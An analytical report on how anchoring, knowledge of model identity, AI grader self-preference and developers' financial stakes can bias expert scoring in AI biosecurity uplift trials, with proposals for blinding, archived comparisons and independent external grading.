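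The two anchors lead to different errors. Suppose a rater's score falls 40% of the way from the correct score to the anchor, roughly as with the estate agents. On Anthropic's 0-to-4 uplift scale, the last model received a 2 and the new one should get a 4. The rater arrives at 3.2 and records a 3. If the next model should also get a 4, the anchor is now 3, so the rater arrives at 3.6 and records a 4. Anthropic's signal for its higher threshold depends on ratings of 4, so a panel that anchored on the last score would notice a sudden improvement one model late. Anchoring on reputation could instead produce a false alarm. A model that should get a 2 but is reputed to be a 4 would come out at 2.8, which rounds to 3.

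Whoever makes the final decision can reasonably treat the last model's score as good evidence about the next model, since most new models are only moderately better than their predecessors. But that person will usually look at the new ratings next to the old ones and treat them as separate evidence. If the raters have already mixed the old score into the new one, the decision-maker counts the old score twice.

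### The Claude Mythos Preview trials

The three human-run evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 show that a model's identity can enter the grading in different ways. In one trial, all ten participants had access to the model and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Several outside experts then evaluated the plans independently. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had substantially uplifted any plan, so the graders could not be blind to the use of AI. Anthropic would consider the result notable only if the plans were also distinguishable from those of earlier models, and the graders judged them consistent with earlier generations.

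That last judgement did not require anyone to know the model's name. Graders could have scored the ten plans shuffled together with plans from an earlier trial, and Anthropic could then have compared the averages. The company does not say whether the graders had the old plans in front of them or relied on memory. If they relied on memory, an anchor would be hard to avoid, because they would be judging the new plans against their impression of the earlier ones. If they expected a modest update, they may have been too ready to call the results consistent.

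The virology protocol trial compared models using rubric scores rather than a direct judgement. Participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not say who graded the protocols, whether they knew which model each group had used, or whether the same people scored every group. Readers therefore cannot tell whether *c* and *m* cancelled.

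People using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This may be chance, since each group had only ten people. The schedule could also have contributed. Everyone had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 groups could spread it over four days and the others over three. The graders may also have changed how strictly they scored between the two trials. If conditions or grading can reverse the order of two models, they could also account for part of the 1.3-failure gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

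The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11 people, and the newer trial had a control group of six. Researchers could compare each model's lead over its own control group, which would remove any difference in leniency that affected a whole trial but would add noise. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2 failures (an assumed figure), the standard error for a direct comparison of the two AI groups would be about 0.86. Including the two control groups would raise it to about 1.33, as large as the gap itself. Subtracting the control groups' scores also wouldn't remove the effect of the model's name if the graders knew which protocols came from which model.

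In the third evaluation, the specialists who worked with the model themselves rated both its uplift, from 0 to 4, and the feasibility of the resulting scenario, from 0 to 3. Some had previously tested Opus 4.6, and two of these gave the same scenario a higher feasibility score with the new model. Comparing scores from the same person is useful because a strict rater is probably strict both times. But these raters knew which model was newer and probably remembered their earlier scores. They had also attempted the scenario once already, so some of the improvement could have come from their own practice. Anthropic does not say how many specialists had tested both models, so the two could be most of that group or a small part of it.

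### What only a user of the model can see

A good argument for letting experts judge a model they have used themselves is that a finished plan does not show how the person arrived at it. Anthropic's specialists found several weaknesses in Mythos Preview that appeared during the work, such as a habit of elaborating on a flawed assumption instead of questioning it. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic first plans and played down practical obstacles until somebody challenged it, then readily revised its plans. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

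A blind grader who received only the final documents might see one sound plan and one poor plan, with no way to tell that the same model had misled both writers at first. The plans would differ because of what the writers already knew. That finding is important to a developer deciding which safeguards a model needs, and it comes from people who knew what they were testing.

Such observations are strongest when other people can check them. If a specialist records an exchange in which the model made an error of scale, a colleague can read it and confirm the error, whatever either of them thinks of the model. A colleague can also check a correct insight that few experts could have supplied, and a single documented example would be serious evidence of capability. Finding no examples is weaker evidence, because a panel of a dozen people can try only a limited number of approaches.

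The numbers that experts attach to their impressions are weaker evidence. Specialists are also poorly placed to estimate how much a model would help a novice, because they notice mistakes that a novice would miss. They may even misjudge how much it helps them, and hiding the model's name would not correct this. Several of the Mythos Preview specialists found the model most useful in areas where they knew least, and one cautioned that this might partly reflect their difficulty in recognising errors outside their own field.

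Some evidence suggests that a model's reputation does not always raise its ratings. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as modestly more capable than Claude Mythos 5, yet every biology expert who had evaluated both models rated the newer one equal to or lower than the older one, and two chemistry experts rated them the same. If the raters had simply rewarded a newer name, the scores should have risen. The biologists' ratings were also consistent with results on a test with an answer key, made up of virology questions that include images, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59.

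These results are evidence against a strong effect of reputation, at least on this panel. They are less informative about the effect of earlier scores, because raters who anchored on their last rating would also tend to repeat it. The virology test measures knowledge, so it cannot show whether the newer model was actually more useful to work with.

### Comparisons in later system cards

Developers still rely on comparisons with named earlier models. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the higher threshold. Such comparisons are natural when a new model arrives every few weeks, but modest differences can add up. If each of five successive models deserved a rating 0.3 points above the last, no single step would look alarming,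 yet the fifth would be 1.5 points above the original model. Comparing every new model with one fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would show the total increase.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a direct rating of uplift that was nearly 80% higher than the rating for Opus 5.5. According to the passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Even so, no report from any model had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

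Both results could be accurate, because a model may do much more work without making the outcome more feasible. But nobody reproduced the reports without AI, so the graders had to estimate how many days that would take. A grader who believes that a newer model does more could easily imagine the work taking longer without it. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether the graders knew which model they were assessing. To test whether the model's name affects the estimates, Anthropic could give new graders a mixture of reports from both models, with every mention of the model removed, and ask for the same estimate.

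Participants made a similar judgement. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 27 of 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic reported that in an earlier exercise with Mythos 5.1, 7 of 9 said the task would have been impossible without it. They too were imagining an alternative they had not tried. A control group attempting even a small part of the task would show whether such guesses are roughly right.

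Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, but wanted to know what number would have counted as reaching it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. Anchoring could cause it to miss one, because graders who start from the last result will tend to understate the first large jump.

OpenAI also used direct expert judgement for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes how two leading experts in pandemic science tried a version of the model without safeguards. Their overall verdict, in a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), was that the model showed weakness in open-ended ideation about threats. The experts knew which model they were using, and a verdict from two people, without scores or a comparison model, is hard to compare with a verdict on the next model. It is still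 useful because they could recognise a dangerous idea if the model produced one.

Another evaluation that Turner describes avoids this problem. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The experiments had already been done, so no grader had to form an opinion of the model. Predicting results is a much narrower skill than helping somebody through a long project, so developers also keep using expert panels.

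### Hiding the model's identity

Even when graders must know that AI was involved, they seldom need to know which model. Developers run most of these tests before release, so a code name would often be enough to hide the model's identity, as long as staff don't introduce it as their most capable model yet. Developers would also need to give old and new models the same interface and tell each model not to reveal its name. Researchers should remove model names from participants' reports, just as they remove other references to AI.

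The same approach works for experts who use the models themselves. Each expert could use an old and a new model, labelled A and B, on two scenarios of similar difficulty, with the order and the pairing of models with scenarios chosen at random. The expert could still record everything an unblinded tester would, including how each model helps or misleads. Some would recognise a model by its style, so researchers should ask each expert at the end to guess which model was which. With 12 experts, and a standard deviation of 1 point in the difference between each expert's two ratings, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 points on the 0–4 scale. That is a large difference, so a panel of this size can establish little about two similar models, whether or not the experts are blinded.

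Code names do not correct for differences between trials in the participants, the time allowed or the rules. To avoid those differences, researchers need to run the groups at the same time and randomly assign people to the new model, the old model or internet search alone. Splitting 60 participants into three groups of 20 instead of two groups of 30 raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%, but it lets researchers measure both the new model's uplift over internet search and its gain over the old model in the same trial.

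A developer that cannot afford to rerun the older groups can mix their archived work into the new batch. Suppose graders once found an average of 6.6 critical failures in a set of old protocols. A new panel scores the old and new protocols together, without labels, and finds an average of 5.9 in the old ones and 4.3 in the new ones. The new panel is more lenient by 0.7 failures, and the fair difference between the models is 1.6. Comparing the new scores with the old published average would have given a difference of 2.3, because it would have counted the new panel's leniency as an improvement in the model.

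Changing an automated test can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic updated its virology test in 2026 and reported scores for older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. The gaps are small, and the company did not consider the changes meaningful, but comparing one model's old score with the other's new score would have mixed differences between the tests with differences between the models. Expert panels change at least as much between trials as software does, and developers can measure how much only by asking the new panel to score old work.

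A citation or a mention of a current event can reveal when an archived plan was written, and graders who scored it the first time may recognise it. Careful editing reduces the first problem, and using new graders avoids the second. Storing detailed plans about weapons also creates a security risk, so a developer might keep a small, well-chosen set instead of every submission. Archiving cannot correct for differences in how the participants worked, such as the extra day that the Opus 4.5 groups had.

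Knowing that a retest follows a safety fix can also influence a grader. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The testers knew why they had received a new version, but this can hardly have changed the result, because a refusal is easy to recognise. The risk of bias is greater when experts score the quality of plans after a fix, as in a retest like Amazon's, because they may look harder for signs that the model has become less helpful.

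To guard against this, researchers can shuffle work from before and after the fix and score it all together. They can also retest an unchanged model as a control, with graders believing that both models may have changed. If the unchanged model's average falls from 3.0 to 2.7 and the fixed model's falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the fix accounts for about 0.5 points of the 0.8-point drop. The other 0.3 points come from graders' expectations or from changes in how they mark.

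### AI graders and their own family of models

An AI grader can favour a model without being told its name, because the text may be familiar. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own summaries from those of other models or people, and scored their own higher than human judges thought they deserved. This preference grew when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better.

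Not every model shows this preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' choices between answers with people's choices. GPT-4 picked its own answers about 10% more often than people picked them, and an early version of Claude about 25% more often, but GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency. The study had too little data to be sure that the models were favouring themselves. These models are now old, so the figures give a reason to test current graders but don't estimate their bias.

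Deleting the model's name does not stop a grader model from favoring the style of its own family. In an uplift study, the risk is greatest when the grader is from the same family as the model participants used. Only the AI arm's work then contains the familiar style, so the grader's preference adds directly to the measured uplift. If two groups used models from different developers, a grader from one of those families could also change which group scores higher.

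Researchers can have models from several developers score all the work and compare the uplift each one finds. If a grader from the same family as the participants' model finds an uplift of 1.2 points and graders from other families find 0.8, the 0.4-point difference suggests self-preference. Close agreement doesn't rule out bias, because AI graders may all favor AI writing, as the two in the study by Liu and colleagues seemed to. A blind human panel should therefore score a sample from both arms, large enough to show whether the AI graders find a wider gap than people do.

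## How employment and payment can shift scores

A grader who does not know which arm a plan came from usually still knows who is paying for the study, and may want it to reach a particular result. The developer also has a stake in the result, and often decides who grades the work, what counts as success and what to publish. A conflict of interest can therefore affect the reported result through these decisions as well as through the grading.

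### From a stake to a reported result

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, reported in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had only the internet, and two other arms also had either Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25% in the control arm, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each model's average by the control average, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. By its own analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would add significant risk.

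A grader who wanted a particular result could raise or lower the AI arm's scores. Scoring the Opus 4 plans seven percentage points higher would have raised the ratio to 2.8. Blinding prevents this if graders cannot guess which arm a plan came from. Anthropic does not say whether Deloitte's graders were blind.

Blinding does not change how lenient a grader is overall. If the graders had taken 4 points off every plan in both arms, the averages would have been 59% and 21%, and the ratio would have risen to 2.81, just over the threshold. Adding 4 points to every plan would have lowered it to 2.31. A grader who wanted a reassuringly low ratio could therefore have marked every plan generously, even though higher marks make the plans themselves look more dangerous.

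A developer can also influence the result by choosing the graders. Experts differ in how strictly they mark and what they believe about AI, and people in a small field often know one another's views. Staff may bias the choice without meaning to, by rehiring an expert whose last report they found sensible instead of one whose report they found alarmist, without asking which expert was right. Blinding the chosen graders to the study arms does not correct for this.

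The wording of the rubric determines which kinds of help earn points. If most of the points are for facts that anybody can find with a search engine, the control arm will do well and the uplift ratio will be low. The AI can help more if most are for solving problems that people rarely write about. Blinding the graders does not correct a slanted rubric, because they still apply it as written. Deloitte updated its rubric between two rounds of testing, and under the new version the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53. Restating the older result was good practice because it let Anthropic compare all three models on the same rubric. But Anthropic does not say what changed in the rubric, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratios depend on the update.

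Where the threshold is set can matter as much as the score. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate how likely each plan was to deliver a weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, to obtain and smuggle material. For plans written or revised with the model, they compared the average estimate with a threshold for each domain, based on the historical success rate of real attempts.

| Domain | Average estimate | Bar | Bar reached? |
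|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% | No |

If the researchers had used the radiological bar of 7% for all four domains, each would have reached it, though the biological one only just. Separate bars make sense for judging whether plans made with AI look more promising than past attempts, while a single bar would make sense for judging how likely an attack is to succeed. Blinding the experts who make the estimates does not affect whether the researchers use separate bars or a single one.

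Excluding participants can shift a small study's result just as much. If the control arm in the Opus 4 trial had nine people, dropping one who scored 25 points above the others' average would have cut the arm's average to about 22% and raised the ratio to just over 2.8. Hiding participants' arms from the people who decide on exclusions prevents this, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but blinding the graders alone does not.

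Finally, the developer decides what to publish. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) includes the high scores for Claude Opus 4 alongside a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. Publishing both is a good sign, but readers cannot know whether a developer has withheld other trials. There can be sound reasons for withholding results. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic says that some of its thresholds and results in this area are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. But the public cannot tell whether a developer is withholding results because of a real security concern or to avoid embarrassment.

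### The direction of the stake

A developer's employees can have reasons to want either a low score or a high one. If a model stays below a capability threshold, the company can release it sooner and with fewer restrictions, and employees who own shares may gain. But some people join AI companies because they worry about dangerous models, and they may be more likely to see danger in a borderline plan. A high score can also support a company's reputation for caution or serve as evidence that its model is impressive. Several of these pressures can affect the same person at once.

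Some employees have a reason to look for weaknesses in their colleagues' work, because finding them is their job. At the time of the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested each model and wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it, although both teams depend on the same employer.

Outside graders have financial interests of their own. A consultancy that hopes for another contract may want to please its client, but it has to guess what the client would like to hear. Its other business may give it the opposite incentive. In April 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy that had graded OpenAI's GPT-4 study. It described the purchase as adding to its services for detecting, preventing and responding to biological threats. A firm that sells such services could benefit if people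 take those threats more seriously.

A study's funders can also have opposing interests. Besides their grant from the Frontier Model Forum, Hong and colleagues had grants from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the non-profit Sentinel Bio, which also had a seat on the advisory board. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, might prefer a finding that AI gives novices little help, while Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, might find it easier to raise support if the study found that AI helps novices a lot. These are guesses from what the organisations do, and nobody has shown that either wanted a particular result.

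Anthropic interpreted the Opus 4 result cautiously, which does not fit the simplest account, in which developers read results in their own favor. The ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so the company could have argued that the risk was acceptable. Instead, it decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and it applied them as a precaution, citing other tests as well. That caution was statistically justified if the 13 points that Anthropic gives as the spread around each average are a standard deviation, because the ratio then has a standard error of nearly 0.5, well above its 0.27 gap from the threshold.

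The decision makes it hard to argue that Anthropic used this trial to avoid safeguards, but it does not show that the scores were accurate. A company that wanted to be known for caution would also have had a reason to make that decision.

### Experts who thought they worked for one side

The clearest evidence that an employer can affect an expert's scores comes from research on forensic experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013), 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were paid to score the case files of sexual offenders. The researchers randomly assigned them to believe that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, so differences in the kind of expert each side usually hires could not explain the effect on scores.

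The study deceived its experts about the work they were doing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they attended a two-day workshop on the tests they would use, and in return agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of cases. Weeks later they came back, met a real attorney and scored the files, not knowing that everyone had the same four. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* gives the advertised fee as $100 per file, so nobody could earn more from a file by scoring it higher or lower.

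Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, or 1.7 points on the 10-point scale used in earlier examples, where the standard deviation is 2. The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether one side's scores shifted or both did. If both shifted equally, each would have been up to 0.85 points away from a neutral score on that scale.

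The bias extended beyond a few extreme cases, though not every expert showed it. UVA Health reports that experts scoring the same person on these tests rarely differ by more than a few points, yet most pairs of experts from opposing sides differed by more than chance could explain.

According to a summary by Palo Alto University, the bias was stronger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires the expert to judge a person's character, than on the Static-99R, which is more structured and needs less judgement. In an uplift study, allegiance should likewise have less effect on the more mechanical rubric items.

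Evaluators still have discretion in interpreting the result of a structured test. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators, which found signs of allegiance in the comparison figures they chose to report. A score looks more worrying when it is reported with reoffending rates for a high-risk group, or over ten years, than with rates for a more typical group or a shorter period. Choosing these figures is similar to choosing the bar in an uplift study. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment, because evaluators who prefer one way of reporting may attract work from the side that likes it.

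Allegiance may also affect judgments more when the material is flawed. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, defence experts may judge flawed evidence more harshly than prosecution experts do. Novices' plans nearly always have flaws, and every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, so graders often have to decide whether a flaw is fatal.

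Allegiance to the client could be weaker in an uplift study than in court, because a forensic expert knows what the client hopes to hear, while a grader hired by an AI developer may not. But in court the other side can hire its own expert, which makes a difference of opinion visible. Graders in an uplift study generally all work for the same client, so a bias they shared would look like agreement.

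Blinding to the arm would not have prevented the kind of shift that Murrie and colleagues found, because that shift depended on knowing the client. If allegiance moved every score equally, it would act like leniency, cancelling out of the difference between arms but remaining in each arm's scores. Hiding the client is sometimes possible. In the Amazon study, participants used the model under the alias "FarSite" to hide the system and its developer from them. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the graders knew who the developer was.

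### Auditors who depended on the plants they inspected

The forensic experts expected the same fee whatever they concluded, but many auditors can lose a customer by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens when that pressure is reduced. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors already needed certification, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

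The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. About half kept the usual arrangement, and the researchers changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

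Engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement, without the auditors expecting it. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of about 80%.

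Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared a firm's reports under the two arrangements. This suggests that the improvement came from auditors changing their behavior under the new rules, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

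The experiment cannot show how much of this came from independence, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. The size of the fee may have mattered. Plants under the usual arrangement reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. The new fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. An expert grader paid for only an hour to read a long plan might likewise skim it, and choosing that grader independently would not help much.

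Applying the result to uplift studies takes some care, because every plant wanted a low reading, while a developer's preference is less certain. The researchers could also check a reading by sending engineers to measure the same chimney again, usually within a couple of weeks, and treat the second reading as close to the truth, whereas a second expert's score for a plan is only another opinion. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Still, the experiment shows that professional certification and the threat of losing it may not be enough to ensure accurate assessments when the organisation under assessment chooses and pays its assessor.

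### Sponsors and central reviewers in medicine

Medicine has much more evidence on sponsorship, though not from experiments. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

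The sponsored studies also tended to have better blinding, so the difference is unlikely to be due to assessors knowing the treatment. Companies may compare their drug with a weak alternative, choose outcomes on which it does well or leave disappointing results unpublished, and blinding prevents none of these. Companies may also mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look likely to work, in which case the favourable results could be correct.

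Studies of cancer trials suggest less bias. The doctors treating the patients usually judge from scans whether a tumour has grown, and a central panel that doesn't know the treatment sometimes reads the same scans. Amit, Mannino and colleagues (2011), in *Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials*, compared the two sets of judgements in 27 trials and found that the estimated treatment effects agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation could be just as high if the treating doctors exaggerated every effect by the same amount, but other comparisons have also often found little bias on average.

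This is reassuring about local assessors, but it is weaker evidence about payment. The drug company commonly pays for both the trial and the central review, so local assessors and central reviewers may depend on the same sponsor. The main difference is that central reviewers do not know the treatment and have never met the patient. Assessors of scans also follow detailed rules about how much a tumour must grow before the growth counts. A grader who must decide whether a plan is feasible has more freedom, and in that respect is closer to the forensic experts who score a person's character.

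These studies make it plausible that a client can shift an expert's scores, especially when the expert has a lot of discretion. They do not justify a standard correction to the scores of graders hired by a developer. The forensic experiment shows a shift between two openly opposed sides, the Gujarat experiment changed several incentives at once, and the cancer trials show that assessors with some involvement in a study can still be accurate on average.

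### Who graded and who paid

The outside organisations that have graded uplift studies were all connected to developers in some way, but the connections varied a great deal.

| Study | Who graded | Connection to developers | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study (2024) | An expert from Gryphon Scientific, then a second outside expert and OpenAI's AI grader | Gryphon worked with OpenAI on the study | Gryphon wrote the tasks and rubrics and trained the participants |
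| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial (2025) | Deloitte | Anthropic used Deloitte as its grader | Deloitte also questioned the model as an expert tester and helped develop automated tests |
| Gupta and colleagues (2026) | 67 experts in weapons, science or security | Staff of the consultancy Nemesys Insights wrote the paper with Amazon employees | Outside experts helped to set the criteria and thresholds |
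| Hong and colleagues (2026) | Blind staff, mostly using instruments | An association of developers was among the funders and had a seat on the advisory board | The research organisation Active Site led the trial |

Gryphon had the widest role within a single study. OpenAI relied on it for the tasks, the rubrics and the first set of scores, and participants gave consent through Gryphon's own ethics process. Using one group of specialists for all this is practical because few people have the necessary knowledge, and not all of them should see the material. But if the group is wrong about what makes a plan dangerous, the same mistake could affect the task, the rubric and the score, and nobody would be in a position to notice.

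The first two rows of the table are also connected. Gryphon's team joined Deloitte after the 2024 purchase, a year before Deloitte graded plans for Anthropic. Neither developer has named the individual graders, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on both studies. A firm with several developers as clients could be less dependent on any one of them, but if only a few developers commission this work, the firm may worry about its reputation with all of them.

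At Amazon, the outside experts were partners in the research. Co-authors have a professional interest in the success of their framework, whatever it finds. But they have more say over how the paper describes their work than a contractor whose report goes only to the client. The paper does not report who paid the 67 graders or how much.

The trial led by Active Site was the least tied to any one developer. Participants in the AI arm could choose among models from three companies, and the funders had no authority over the design. However, two of the funders sat on the advisory board, which had the power to authorise publication after considering the ethical risks. The researchers thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with designing and running the study, and declare no competing interests. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring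 a larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, and that study appears to be this trial. These connections had less room to affect scores than in a study that relied on expert opinion, because instruments produced most of the measurements.

None of these relationships is evidence of a biased score. Nor do the results suggest that graders simply told developers what they wanted to hear. Amazon's experts found material uplift in one domain, and Deloitte's scores contributed to Anthropic's decision to add safeguards. But four studies of different models and tasks are far too few to reveal a pattern.

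No published uplift study appears to have tested whether in-house and outside graders give different scores to the same work. OpenAI came closest when it used its own AI grader to check answers that outside experts had already scored, but it did not publish how often the two agreed. The agreement rate would not have shown whether employees score differently from outsiders, because the in-house grader was software.

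Properly testing whether employment affects scores would require more graders than most studies use. Suppose individual experts differ in leniency by a standard deviation of 1 point on the 10-point scale, and employees are on average 1 point more lenient than outsiders. Researchers would need about 16 graders of each kind, all scoring the same large set of plans, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only two or three graders of each kind, they could not distinguish an effect of employment from individual differences in leniency, however many plans each person scored.

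## Independent external graders: arrangements, benefits and costs

If a developer's money and choices can influence grading, an obvious remedy is to have outsiders score the work. But graders can work for another organisation and still have no say over how the developer picked them, what they score or whether anyone sees the result. Their independence depends on who makes five decisions:

- who selects the graders
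- who pays them
- who writes the rubric
- who holds the code that links each piece of work to its arm
- who may publish the scores

### Who decides what

A developer can have an uplift study graded by its own staff, hired contractors, a separately funded body (such as a non-profit organisation) or a government institute. The table shows who would usually make each decision, although agreements differ.

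| Decision | In-house graders | Hired contractors | Separately funded body | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting graders | Developer | Developer, or the firm it chose | The body | The institute |
| Paying them | Developer | Developer | Donors or a common fund | Taxpayers |
| Writing the rubric | Developer | Either | The body, perhaps with the developer's advice | The institute, perhaps with the developer's advice |
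| Holding the code | Developer | Whoever runs the trial | Whoever runs the trial | Whoever runs the trial |
| Publishing | Developer | Developer, unless the contract says otherwise | The body, within the terms of its access | The institute, within the terms of its access and government policy |

A contractor may control none of these decisions. The developer picks a consultancy, pays it by the hour, and sends it a finished rubric and a set of coded plans. The developer keeps the key to the codes and publishes only the average score for each arm. The consultants may score every plan honestly, but they cannot publicly object to a slanted rubric or check that the published averages match their scores.

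The word "external" covers several kinds of work. OpenAI sorts its outside collaborations into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. In the last kind, experts try the model on tasks from their own field and give "structured input" into an assessment that OpenAI itself makes.

Evaluators with more control may also accept limits. METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, though neither ran an uplift study. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio's general policy lets developers flag confidential business information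 for removal but does not let them conceal unfavourable findings. Readers cannot compare METR's published post with the draft to check whether OpenAI changed its conclusions, though the right of approval alone does not show that it did.

The same organisation could be a paid contractor in one study and separately funded in the next. SecureBio, for example, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applies.

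A government institute doesn't need developers' money, but it may depend on politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants its country's companies to lead in AI, or has fallen out with one of them, could prefer a particular score.

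Developers can also give another body a say in choosing reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The Trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is weaker than letting the Trust choose, because the company still decides which names to put forward, but it prevents the company from appointing a friendly reviewer on its own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not yet requested a review.

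Even graders who control all five decisions may have no influence over the capability threshold. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The same score from an expert panel could lead to different safeguards before and after that change.

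### What the case for outsiders depends on

The argument for outside graders has four premises:

1. A developer's stake in the result could distort the scores.
2. Outside graders have a weaker stake, or at least a different one.
3. They can judge the work about as well as the developer's staff.
4. Somebody besides the developer learns what they found.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, give the usual reason for thinking that a developer's stake matters. A high score brings extra safety work and restrictions, so developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities or not to test for them thoroughly. The experiments with forensic experts and pollution auditors make such a bias plausible, but the case for external graders doesn't require proof of it, because readers who can't rule it out have to trust the developer or discount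 the result. Ho and Berg examined eight developers and concluded that, for most tests without a public description, they could do little more than trust the companies.

Outside graders may have a stake of their own. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. But Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Those ties might bias a grader towards judging a plan dangerous, just as hoping for a release might bias an employee the other way.

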